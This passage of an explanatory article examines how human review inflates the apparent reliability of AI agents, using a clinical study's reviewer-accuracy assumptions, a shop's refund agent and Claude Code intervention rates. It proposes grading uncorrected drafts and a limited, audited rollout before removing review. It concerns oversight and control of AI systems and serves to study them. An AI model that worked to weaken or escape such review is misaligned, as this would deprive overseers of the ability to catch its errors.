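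Some claims can still hold after a much larger drop in reviewers' accuracy than others can. The clinical study in *READY or Not* assumed that reviewers would be right on 90% of escalated cases. Claude Sonnet 5 would still have met the 76% target if they had been right on 67.7%, but GPT-5.6-Luna would have met it only if they had been right on at least 89.0%. If reviewers' accuracy fell by two points, a hospital using GPT-5.6-Luna would have to withdraw its claim or send more cases to people.

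### Why a supervised record is not enough

Suppose the shop has run the agent for a year with employees catching 70% of its errors, and a manager now proposes to let it pay customers directly. According to the records, 94.6% of refunds were right and employees approved 87.4% of drafts unchanged. The agent's own success rate is 82%, lower than both figures, because the first includes the employees' corrections and the second counts the errors they missed as successes.

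Weaker review raises the approval rate even when the drafts are no better. At a catch rate of 40%, employees approve 92.8% of drafts, and if they approve everything, the rate is 100%. A company that treats approvals as proof of reliability will therefore see the strongest case for removing review when its reviewers catch the smallest share of errors.

A falling intervention rate also doesn't show how often an agent would succeed without human help. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on Anthropic staff's hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. That is good evidence that the staff needed to help less, but the successes still included their help.

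The year's drafts are still useful if the shop saved them before anyone made corrections and nobody helped the agent while it worked. A specialist could grade a random sample of 200, including both approved and rejected drafts. If 164 were right, the 95% interval for the agent's success rate would be 76% to 87%, which would rule out direct payment under a 10% error limit.

Even a better result would not cover everything that changes when the review ends. Employees may have kept the hardest requests for themselves, and dishonest customers may try harder once they learn nobody checks. In VentureBeat's August survey, 61% of respondents whose organisations test agents and other AI features before release said at least one had passed testing and then caused a failure that customers saw. The shop could start by letting the agent pay only refunds under $20, with a daily limit on the total, while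 a specialist audits a random sample of the payments.
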